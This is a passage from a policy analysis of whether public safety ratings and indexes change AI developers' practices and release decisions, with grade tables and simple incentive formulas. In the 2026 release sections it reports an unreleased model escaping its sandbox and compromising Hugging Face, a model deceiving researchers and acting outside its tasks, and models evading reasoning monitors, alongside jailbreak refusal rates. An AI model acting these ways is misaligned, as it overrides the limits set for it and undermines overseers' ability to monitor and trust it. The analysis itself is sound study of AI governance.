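Government purchasers, app stores and insurers could also exclude models with poor grades, though it is unclear how much any of them do. Insurers have a particular reason to, because they would pay for some of the damage. The App Store chart that Claude topped in March ranks apps by popularity, regardless of their safety records.

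### Why buyers put little pressure on developers

Many people use AI without buying anything. Klesel and Messer (2026), who study energy labels for AI models, note that most users rely on cloud services that often seem free. Refusing to buy fish hurts a fishing fleet, but a developer loses no subscription when a free user leaves. It may still lose advertising or future customers.

AI inside another product is harder to refuse. Common Sense Media found that 75% of children aged 9 to 17 had used AI summaries in search results, more than any other form of AI. Users don't choose these summaries, which appear with the search results, so a rating has to influence whoever sets the defaults.

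Switching chatbots also takes effort, because people build up saved conversations and habits with the one they use. Lee suggests that a new feature for importing memories from other chatbots may have helped Claude in March. Organisations have more to move. In *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes*, Meltzer (2026) reports Google's claim that 150 million students and teachers use its Classroom platform. Schools that replaced it would have to retrain staff and transfer coursework as well as find another chatbot.

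Even a well-informed company that can switch easily may prefer the riskier model if it is better at the job. Let V be the extra value the company gets from the riskier model each year, H the extra harm that model is likely to cause, and s the share of the harm that the company itself would pay for. A company that considers only its own costs will choose the safer model if:

s × H > V

Suppose the riskier model is worth $500,000 a year more to the company and causes $2 million more in expected harm. If the company would pay for 5% of the harm, the added risk costs it only $100,000, so it chooses the riskier model. The company and everyone else together are then $1.5 million worse off. The company would do better with the safer model only if it had to pay for more than a quarter of the harm.

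Parents have more reason to act on a rating of products for children, because the harm would fall on their own family. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, most customers would bear only a tiny share of the harm, and a red rating doesn't by itself change that. But if a court or an insurer held customers responsible for ignoring the red rating, they would have to pay for more of the harm, which would give them a financial reason to switch.

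## Have AI developers changed their practices after being graded?

A developer that loses few customers over a bad grade may still act on it, because lawmakers and the developer's staff and investors can see the grade too. But a change that follows a grade isn't necessarily a response to it. The grade is more likely to be the cause if the developer gives it as the reason or does something that only the rater had asked for, and less likely if a lawsuit, a new law or a press scandal gave the developer another reason to make the change. By these tests, grades have probably led several companies to publish more about their work. There is much less evidence that grades have made the models safer.

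### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has now graded AI companies four times:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
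| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| *Number of indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Number of experts* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Six companies appear in every edition. Their average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before slipping to 1.63.

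The first rise is hard to interpret because the institute rebuilt much of the index after the first edition. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave Anthropic a D+ for transparency and communication. Seven months later, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave it an A- for the equivalent domain, renamed information sharing. That jump accounts for roughly 0.4 of the 0.51 points Anthropic gained overall. But the first version of the domain covered lobbying and testimony to policymakers, and companies that didn't answer the institute's survey lost one grade step. The second version moved lobbying to another domain and added criteria such as whether a company publishes its system prompts. Anthropic may have become more open, but it would probably have gained points even if it hadn't.

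Z.ai's and DeepSeek's scores both rose sharply in December 2025. The institute had acknowledged in July that its method was "rather Western-centric", since it rewarded voluntary self-governance, which is less common among Chinese companies. By December the panel included Yi Zeng, an AI professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the index had a section on Chinese regulation. These scores may have risen partly because the graders understood the two companies better.

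The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because 35 of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) came from the previous edition. Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in the second, and only Meta scored higher. Some of the drops were tiny. OpenAI, for example, went from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. The new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, also gave the experts more reasons to lower scores, and the panel itself had lost two experts and gained one. But xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point, which is harder to attribute to small changes in the method.

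### Answering the survey

Companies have clearly responded to the index by answering its survey. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI answered it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed the institute to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. OpenAI answered in July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in December, and Meta in 2026.

Cumming (2025) wrote in the institute's announcement of the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". Five was the highest number so far, but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not taken part before.

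The index almost certainly prompted these answers, since only the rater had asked for them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (December 2025) had listed completing the survey as one way for Meta to raise its score, and Meta completed the next one. The institute had also cut the survey from 85 questions to about 35, which made it easier to complete.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth mostly because of what it published and disclosed. It published a more detailed safety framework, and its grade for frameworks rose from D+ to C-, while its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+. The experts also credited it with more internal and external testing. But its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. The experts cited sexual conversations with its companion chatbots and a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety.

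xAI went the other way. It had answered the first three surveys and then skipped the fourth. Between those editions its grade for information sharing fell from C to D, and its grade for governance from D to F. Three rounds of cooperation had never earned xAI more than a D overall, so it may have seen little reason to continue.

### Weaker pledges to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened one of their most demanding promises while the institute was already grading them. All six companies in the first edition had signed the Seoul commitments, voluntary pledges from an international summit in 2024. They had promised to set conditions under which they would pause development if they couldn't manage the risks.

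By July 2026 the institute's experts judged that Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to rivals. The experts thought Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

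Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks nevertheless rose from C+ to B- in the same edition. One expert wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel also credited it with detailed definitions, risk tiers and outside review. The first edition had a separate indicator for conditional pauses. Later editions graded frameworks on four broad indicators, based on work by the non-profit SaferAI: how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. A company could therefore weaken its pledge and make up for it with better documentation elsewhere. A critical score for dropping the pledge, like those in the seafood method, would have prevented that.

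A tougher grade might still not have preserved the pledges. A company that stops alone could lose its lead to rivals that carry on, which would harm it far more than a drop from B- to C. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on other leading companies stopping too.

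### Advice and results

The July 2025 edition gave each company specific advice on how to improve its grade with "relatively modest effort". That makes it possible to check what companies did with it a year later:

| Company | Some of the advice, July 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | Published |
| Google DeepMind | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | Not published in full |
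| Meta | Do more risk assessment and publish the results | More internal and external testing |
| xAI | Strengthen its draft safety framework | Published a framework, but with no clear decision-maker or audit |
| Z.ai | Publish the safety framework it had promised | Not published |
| DeepSeek | Develop and publish a safety framework | Not published |
| All seven companies | Publish a concrete plan for controlling highly advanced AI | Experts found no explicit strategy even at the leading companies |

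Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, which tells staff how they can report concerns, is some of the better evidence that the index changed a developer's practices. The institute asked for a particular document, and by December 2025 Anthropic had shared details in the survey and promised to publish the policy soon. But campaigners were asking AI companies for the same thing, and California had passed a law that protects AI whistleblowers. OpenAI, whose policy the institute treated as the standard, had published it only after reporters revealed that the company was using very restrictive agreements to stop people criticising it.

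xAI and Meta had other reasons to write safety frameworks as well. Both had promised one in Seoul before the institute published its first grades, and the 2026 edition links the latest round of updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. The index may have influenced what the companies put in their frameworks, but they would probably have published something without it.

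The companies did least about the hardest request, which was to control AI systems much more capable than people. Nobody yet knows how to do that, whereas a company can write a whistleblowing policy with some legal help and a few meetings. Bad grades alone can't solve the control problem, but they could push companies to spend more on looking for a solution.

### Why transparency rose and then fell

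The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose, has a slightly longer record. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. These are the six companies that appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
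| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| *Average of the six* | 36 | 54 | 43 |

In 2023 the researchers scored only what companies had already made public. In 2024 they used the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write reports, which could include information they had not disclosed before. Wan and colleagues report that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. About half the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer came from this new information. Some companies also set up internal processes for preparing the reports.

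These reports are the strongest evidence that a rating changed what AI companies do, because the companies wrote them for the rater. Some of the new information required no change in how the companies worked. Several gained points by explaining that they didn't use human labour to create training data. Others revealed how much computing power they had used to train their models, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

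The 2025 test was harder, and only nine of its indicators stayed the same. For example, a company could no longer earn a point for saying that its language model could generate text. It had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The fall from 58 to 41 therefore exaggerates how much less companies disclosed.

Some of the fall was real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Mistral wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and lost 37 points. Anthropic didn't write one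 in 2025 either, but lost only 5.

Wan and colleagues suggest several reasons why companies withhold information. Disclosing training data could help copyright holders who are suing them. Details about computing power could help competitors, and publishing a model's risks could make it easier for injured users to sue. But these pressures can't explain everything, since IBM earned every point for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources used to build its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Stanford HAI likewise attributes the pattern mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

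Customers may influence how much a company discloses. The three companies with the highest scores sell mainly to other businesses. Those businesses take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products, so they want to know more about it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If they are right, a rater could get these companies to disclose more by raising the passing grade than by praising the top scorer.

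The index still prompted some new disclosures in its harder year. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their model weights from theft. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House they would secure their weights had published nothing about it. Wan and colleagues credit their index with some of the improvement, although the two studies covered different companies.

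The index may have a larger effect through the law. Wan and colleagues say that policymakers drew on the 2023 edition for the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also helped write the EU's code of practice for AI developers. A company that ignores a researcher's request for information may eventually have to give it to a regulator. The code appeared midway through the 2025 scoring, too late to affect the scores much.

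### Chatbots rated as risky for children

A company that wants a better rating from Common Sense Media has to change what children can do with its product. In September 2025, the organization rated the under-13 and teen versions of Google's Gemini High risk. Google acknowledged that some of Gemini's answers weren't working as intended and said it had added safeguards. It also disputed parts of the test, saying they seemed to involve features that users under 18 couldn't access.

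The rating probably led to these safeguards, since Google was replying directly to the rater's findings. The safeguards' effect is much harder to judge, because Google didn't describe them in enough detail for outsiders to test. Common Sense Media still rated the school edition of Gemini High risk four months later.

ChatGPT's rating got worse after OpenAI had added protections, a sequence that resembles the lobster dispute. The company launched parental controls at the end of September 2025, and in October Common Sense Media moved ChatGPT from Moderate to High risk. The downgrade came too late to have prompted the controls. A more likely cause was a lawsuit filed in August by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself. A rater can be right to lower a grade despite new protections, if they are weak or its tests have found more serious problems, but it should explain which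 failures caused the downgrade.

Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, made the biggest change of these companies. In April 2025 Common Sense Media said that nobody under 18 should use AI companions, including Character.AI's. In October the company announced that it would bar minors from open-ended conversations with its characters, and the ban took effect in November. This was close to what Common Sense Media had recommended, but the company cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. Families had been suing it since 2024, some over the deaths of their children, and the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry in September. The rating may have added to the pressure, but there is no sign that it was decisive.

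Meta announced changes even sooner after a bad rating, but it had probably begun work on them before the rating came out. Common Sense Media rated Meta's chatbot Unacceptable at the end of August 2025, and about a day later Meta said it was training its AI not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. Two weeks earlier, Reuters had revealed internal guidelines that allowed the chatbot to have "sensual" conversations with children, and a US senator had opened an investigation.

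xAI had received an F for current harms in the AI Safety Index of December 2025. In January 2026 it restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people, after users had made sexual images of women and children and regulators in several countries had started investigations. Common Sense Media published a very critical assessment of Grok later that month, too late to have caused the restrictions. The F came early enough, but xAI acted only once the images had become an international scandal.

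In all these cases the companies changed protections, such as filters, age limits and the training that teaches a model what to refuse. The rating looks like the main cause only in Gemini's case. Raters, reporters and lawyers often respond to the same harm at the same time, so separating their effects would require internal company records or a comparison with similar chatbots that nobody had rated.

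### More documents than safer models

The AI Safety Index itself suggests that companies have improved their documents more than their products. Its grades for safety frameworks depend largely on what companies have written down, while its grades for current harms depend more on how their models behave:

| Company | Safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | Current harms, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ to B- | B- to B- |
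| OpenAI | D- to C+ | D+ to C |
| Google DeepMind | D- to C | C+ to C |
| Meta | F to C- | D to D- |
| Z.ai | F to D- | D+ to C- |
| xAI | F to D | D to F |

All six companies' grades for frameworks improved, but only OpenAI and Z.ai improved their grades for current harms. The institute changed the indicators in both domains, and the new indicators on incidents and military use probably lowered the grades for current harms. A model could also have become safer while the public learned about more of the harm it caused. But if better frameworks were already making products much safer, the grades for current harms should have improved more.

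Companies can also improve their documents more easily than the safety of their models in response to grades. A company can publish a policy within weeks, and a rater can read it and award the points. Making a model safer may take months of research, and the improvement may not show up on the rater's tests. The next model may then be more capable and need stronger protections.

Changes in testing practices have been mixed, and some practices have gotten worse. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic as the only company to have run a human uplift trial, which tested whether AI could help people with a biological attack. A year later, no company had run one on the model under review, but Anthropic still had the highest overall grade.

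## Could a public rating change whether or when a model is released?

A developer gives up far more by holding back a finished model than by publishing a policy. Even so, several developers delayed, restricted or changed models in 2026. The known reasons were the companies' own tests, an accident and pressure from the US government, not a grade from an outside rater.

### What changed releases in 2026

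In June, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration also asked OpenAI the same month to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. A government with that much power doesn't need a public rating to stop or delay a release, though it could use one to decide which models to examine first.

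The next delay followed an accident in which AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its security. It cited both the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the top risk level in the company's own safety framework.

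In September OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to launch the following month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and did things outside its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI may have had political reasons too, because *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) says the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Waiting was also easier for OpenAI because it had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. An outside rater couldn't have graded a model it had never seen.

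Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, which is a kind of reformulation. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). But the previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still much better at hacking, and a three-colour rating might not have shown the drop from removing the material.

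Anthropic announced the longest of these delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic already had the best grade in the AI Safety Index, so it was probably not trying to escape a bad comparison with its rivals.

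### OpenAI's own top risk rating

One rating did affect a release in 2026, but the developer gave it to itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical, for abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For hacking, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

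- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, and confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen that test's answers in training, the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. These flaws were in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. While taking the second test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that could take control of a computer when the browser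 opened a single file.

Under the framework, OpenAI can release a model rated High, or even Critical, if it has adequate safeguards. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security would be good enough. An internal safety group judges whether the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the company's leaders can overrule it.

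Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI followed the rule on halting development. It paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* names two dangers that the safeguards have to cover, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, but sets no standard for judging whether the safeguards are good enough against either. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already pointed out that the company had not worked out how to respond to Critical models. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. The company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it appears to have released Astra under the old version.

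OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities at first. OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse more often. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other software checked for misuse and could stop a task midway. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

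The company also published some unfavourable results. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, but its written reasoning was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the company's monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, again with a Critical rating for hacking. It was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for its ability to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet". But OpenAI also reported that the model had become less resistant to some attempts to get around its safeguards, so the company had changed which requests the model would refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

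An outside test soon supported the Critical rating. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the models on the hardest simulated company network it had built. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off, so the results reflect what the models could do, not how easily a customer could misuse them.

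OpenAI's rating therefore delayed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks and added protections, but it didn't keep either model off the market. It had this limited effect because the company had decided in advance what a Critical rating would require. A public rater by itself can't attach such requirements to a red grade. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer would have to impose them, or the developer would have to promise to meet them.

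A model rated Critical also wouldn't necessarily be rated red, because Critical describes a model's abilities before safeguards, whereas a traffic-light rating would take the safeguards into account too. If OpenAI's safeguards worked very well, the ordinary version of GPT-6.2 Astra could be yellow or even green for misuse.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a finished model would get a red grade today. The developer can release it now, or spend d weeks and an extra sum c on protections that would earn it a yellow. The model brings in R a week if nobody refuses to buy it. The developer will replace it T weeks from today, even if it launches late, so every week of waiting is a week of lost sales. Buyers who refuse red-rated models provide a share s of the revenue. Over the T weeks, the developer earns:

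release now: R × (1 − s) × T

wait: R × (T − d) − c

Waiting earns more if:

s > (d + c/R) / T

In an invented example, waiting delays a model's release by six weeks, and the extra protections cost two weeks' revenue, for a total cost of eight weeks' revenue. If the developer will replace the model after 26 weeks, waiting is more profitable only if buyers who refuse red-rated models provide more than 8/26 of the revenue, or 31%. If it will replace the model after 10 weeks, those buyers have to provide more than 80%.

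The shorter period is closer to OpenAI's recent pace. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and published the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than 11 weeks later. There is little evidence that buyers choose AI by its risk rating, so a share of 31% would be surprising and one of 80% very unlikely. Fast replacement also weakens a rating because a developer has limited time to sell each model before a better one comes out, a pressure with no parallel in fishing.

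Other assumptions change the answer considerably. These cases use the same invented costs:

| Case | Share needed if replaced after 26 weeks | Share needed if replaced after 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 31% | 80% |
| A rival uses the delay to take 10% of the model's later sales | 38% | 84% |
| An older model earns 80% as much during the wait | 12% | 32% |
| A red grade also costs four weeks' revenue in other ways | 15% | 40% |

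The third case may help explain why OpenAI could drop GPT-6.1 Astra. With GPT-6 Astra on sale, each week of delay cost only the extra revenue the newer model would have brought in. The case assumes the developer withdraws the old model when it releases the new one. If the old one stays on sale, buyers who refuse a red-rated model can keep using it, and the developer has less reason to wait.

In the fourth case, the other costs could be lawsuits, higher insurance premiums, staff who leave, or customers who still distrust the company when its next model comes out. If those costs reached eight weeks' revenue, the company would be better off waiting even if no buyer cared about the colour. A regulator or an insurer could therefore affect a release even when customers alone would not.

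Rivals also affect s. A bank that wants to avoid red-rated models can do so only if a yellow or green one meets its needs. If every leading model is red, s is close to zero and no developer gains by waiting alone. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. A rater could make such an agreement easier to check, but would be of little use to a developer deciding alone.

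OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge its own change, judge that this change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. An independent grade would be better evidence of the rival's safeguards than a competitor's opinion, but a poor grade could also give OpenAI a reason to lower its requirements.

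The formula makes waiting look more attractive than it is, because it leaves out buyers who dislike yellow and treats protection as a single payment. In the Californian supermarket trial, only sales of yellow-rated seafood clearly fell, so a developer might wait six weeks and still lose customers. Some protection also costs money for as long as the model runs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

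### Releasing first and repairing later

A third option for a developer that offers its model online is to release it with a red grade, sell it to everyone who doesn't mind, and add the protections while it is on sale. This earns R × (1 − s) × d more than waiting, so as long as anyone will buy a red-rated model, sales alone never give the developer a reason to wait.

They can still give it a reason to repair the model. Improving a model that is already on sale pays if:

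s > (c/R) / (T − d)

With the same numbers, that is 10% for a model that lasts 26 weeks and 50% for one that lasts 10. A public rating is therefore more likely to get a developer to strengthen an online model's safeguards after launch than to delay the launch. Those later repairs don't help people harmed in the first six weeks, which could be long enough for a serious cyberattack.

The rater could remove some of this advantage by refusing to change a model's first grade for a set period. If a red grade stayed in place for at least 13 weeks, waiting would earn more once buyers who refuse red provided over 46% of revenue for a model that lasts 26 weeks. But the share needed to make a later repair worthwhile would rise from 10% to about 15%. Los Angeles restaurants could pay for a quick reinspection, which rewarded them for fixing faults. A rater that holds grades in place to influence launches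 would weaken that incentive.

None of this applies once a developer has published a model's weights, because it can't repair other people's copies.

### Getting a grade before release

Most existing ratings come out too late to affect a launch. Since the last AI Safety Index came out in July, OpenAI has launched GPT-6 Astra and then a newer model. The UK institute was much faster, but it published its network test two weeks after the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra. In two weeks, copies of a downloadable model can spread far beyond the developer's control.

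The tests themselves needn't take long. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the model beat the institute's hardest network in that time. Testing safeguards takes longer, and the rater also has to check its results and hear the developer's objections.

Some outsiders already get access to models before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published on launch day, includes results from the UK institute and from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A rater with the same access could send the developer a provisional colour, with reasons, while there was still time to change the model or its release date. The rater would publish the final colour on launch day, so that buyers saw it before they signed contracts or built products on the model.

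An early rating would change the decision most for open-weight models. A red could lead the developer to offer the model only online, filter its training data and train it again, or release a less capible version. The rater might not need private access if the developer released the model online before publishing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro online on 23 October and made the weights public on 4 November, as Raschka records in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone could test the online version for 12 days before the release became irreversible. The rater would still need the weights to find out how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

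Early access creates problems of its own. A developer could show the rater only the models it expected to do well. It might also drop a model because of a provisional red rating, and the public would never learn about the rating's biggest success. The rater could partly address this by agreeing in advance to publish a grade for every released model and a yearly count of models that were not released.

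A rater without access to a model could still influence its launch by publishing the tests and thresholds well in advance. The developer could then predict its grade, as food companies in Chile could work out whether a recipe would need a warning label. This works for capability tests, but a developer that knows every question in a safeguard test can train its model to pass that test without improving its safeguards more broadly.

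Large buyers could give developers a reason to give a rater access to their models before launch. If cloud providers and government departments refused to offer or use ungraded models, a developer would lose sales until its model had a grade. The rater then wouldn't have to rely on the developer's goodwill to get early access.

### Red as an advertisement

A red rating could attract customers if they take it as proof that a model is powerful. The skill that lets a model attack a network also helps a security team find weaknesses in its own network. Seafood is different, because catching a fish in a way that drowns turtles doesn't make it taste better.

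Some coverage of GPT-6 Astra treated the danger as a selling point. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presents OpenAI's risk warning as a measure of how good the model is. The Critical rating didn't noticeably hurt demand. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan within about a week of the launch. That doesn't show that the rating attracted anyone, because Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released and people would probably have rushed to try it without a warning.

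In the release formula, s should therefore be the share of revenue lost to a red grade minus any share gained from it. Suppose buyers who provide 10% of revenue refuse to buy red-graded models, but the grade attracts new customers who add 12%. The developer then earns more with a red grade than with a yellow one, and has no commercial reason to delay the release or fix the model.

The best way to discourage companies from advertising a red grade is to grade the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, so both score 1 for capability. One scores 4 for its strong safeguards, and the other scores 1. If only the higher of a model's two scores counts for misuse, the first model is green and the second is red. A red grade then means that a dangerous model is poorly protected, which few companies would advertise. The rater could help by describing red grades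 in those terms and leaving rankings of hacking skill to others.

This reply works less well for customers who want a model with few restrictions. Some are researchers tired of false alarms, and others want help committing crimes.

### A guide for attackers

Those criminals could use a public rating to choose which model to try first. A skilled group would learn little from the rating, because it can test the safeguards of a dozen models itself. But the rating might save weeks for less skilled people, who are the ones safeguards mainly stop.

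Developers already publish some of this information. When OpenAI published the refusal rates of 91.5% and 59%, it also told attackers that GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to manipulate than Astra. The company presumably decided that customers' trust mattered more than keeping this secret. Attackers would learn less from a colour than from those percentages, particularly if many models shared it.

For online models, the rater can reduce the danger further by copying security researchers, who tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. OpenAI is doing this with the two browser flaws that Astra found. The rater could give the developer a short, fixed time to close a gap, then publish the colour without the prompts that exposed the gap. The deadline has to be firm, or a developer could keep a red grade secret by never finishing the repair.

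The objection is much stronger for a downloadable model with a rare and dangerous ability, such as some of the biological tools that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated red without naming. The developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, and an attacker who learns about the model can keep using it for years. If such a model is already public, the rater should probably warn governments and the sites that host it before deciding whether to name it. Publishing a red grade before the weights are released carries much less of this risk, because attackers can't download the model yet and the developer can still cancel the release.

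## How could developers raise a rating without lowering the risk?

A developer with a red grade can make its model safer, or it can look for an easier way to improve the grade. Gaming a rating means raising the score without a matching fall in the risk it is meant to measure. Developers have an incentive to game any rating that people care about. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control behaviour. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

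Suppose a rater counts the safety documents each company publishes. Before the count affects grades, careful companies probably publish more, so it is a rough guide to how careful a company is. Once it affects grades, a careless company can hire writers to produce more documents. The count then rises everywhere and no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones.

### Stopping just past the threshold

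The Energy Star label requires a refrigerator to use a set percentage less electricity than the legal maximum. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, found that full-size refrigerators on the US market from 2003 to 2010 clustered at two levels of efficiency, the legal minimum and the exact level required for the label. Few models were more efficient than the label required. The government raised the required saving from 10% to 15% in 2004 and to 20% in 2008, with about a year's notice each time. Manufacturers quickly brought out models that met the new requirement and dropped those that had lost the label.

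These refrigerators did use less electricity, so stopping at the limit isn't strictly gaming. But a label can make the improvement look larger than it is. Houde reports that some shoppers rely on the label alone and will pay much more for it than they can expect to save on electricity.

The obvious countermeasure is to keep raising the threshold, which worked for refrigerators. This forces producers to redesign their products, and Houde mentions that it may also give them a reason to hold back better technology so that the next limit is less strict. A year's notice of each increase would also be too long for AI, where a model may lead for less than three months.

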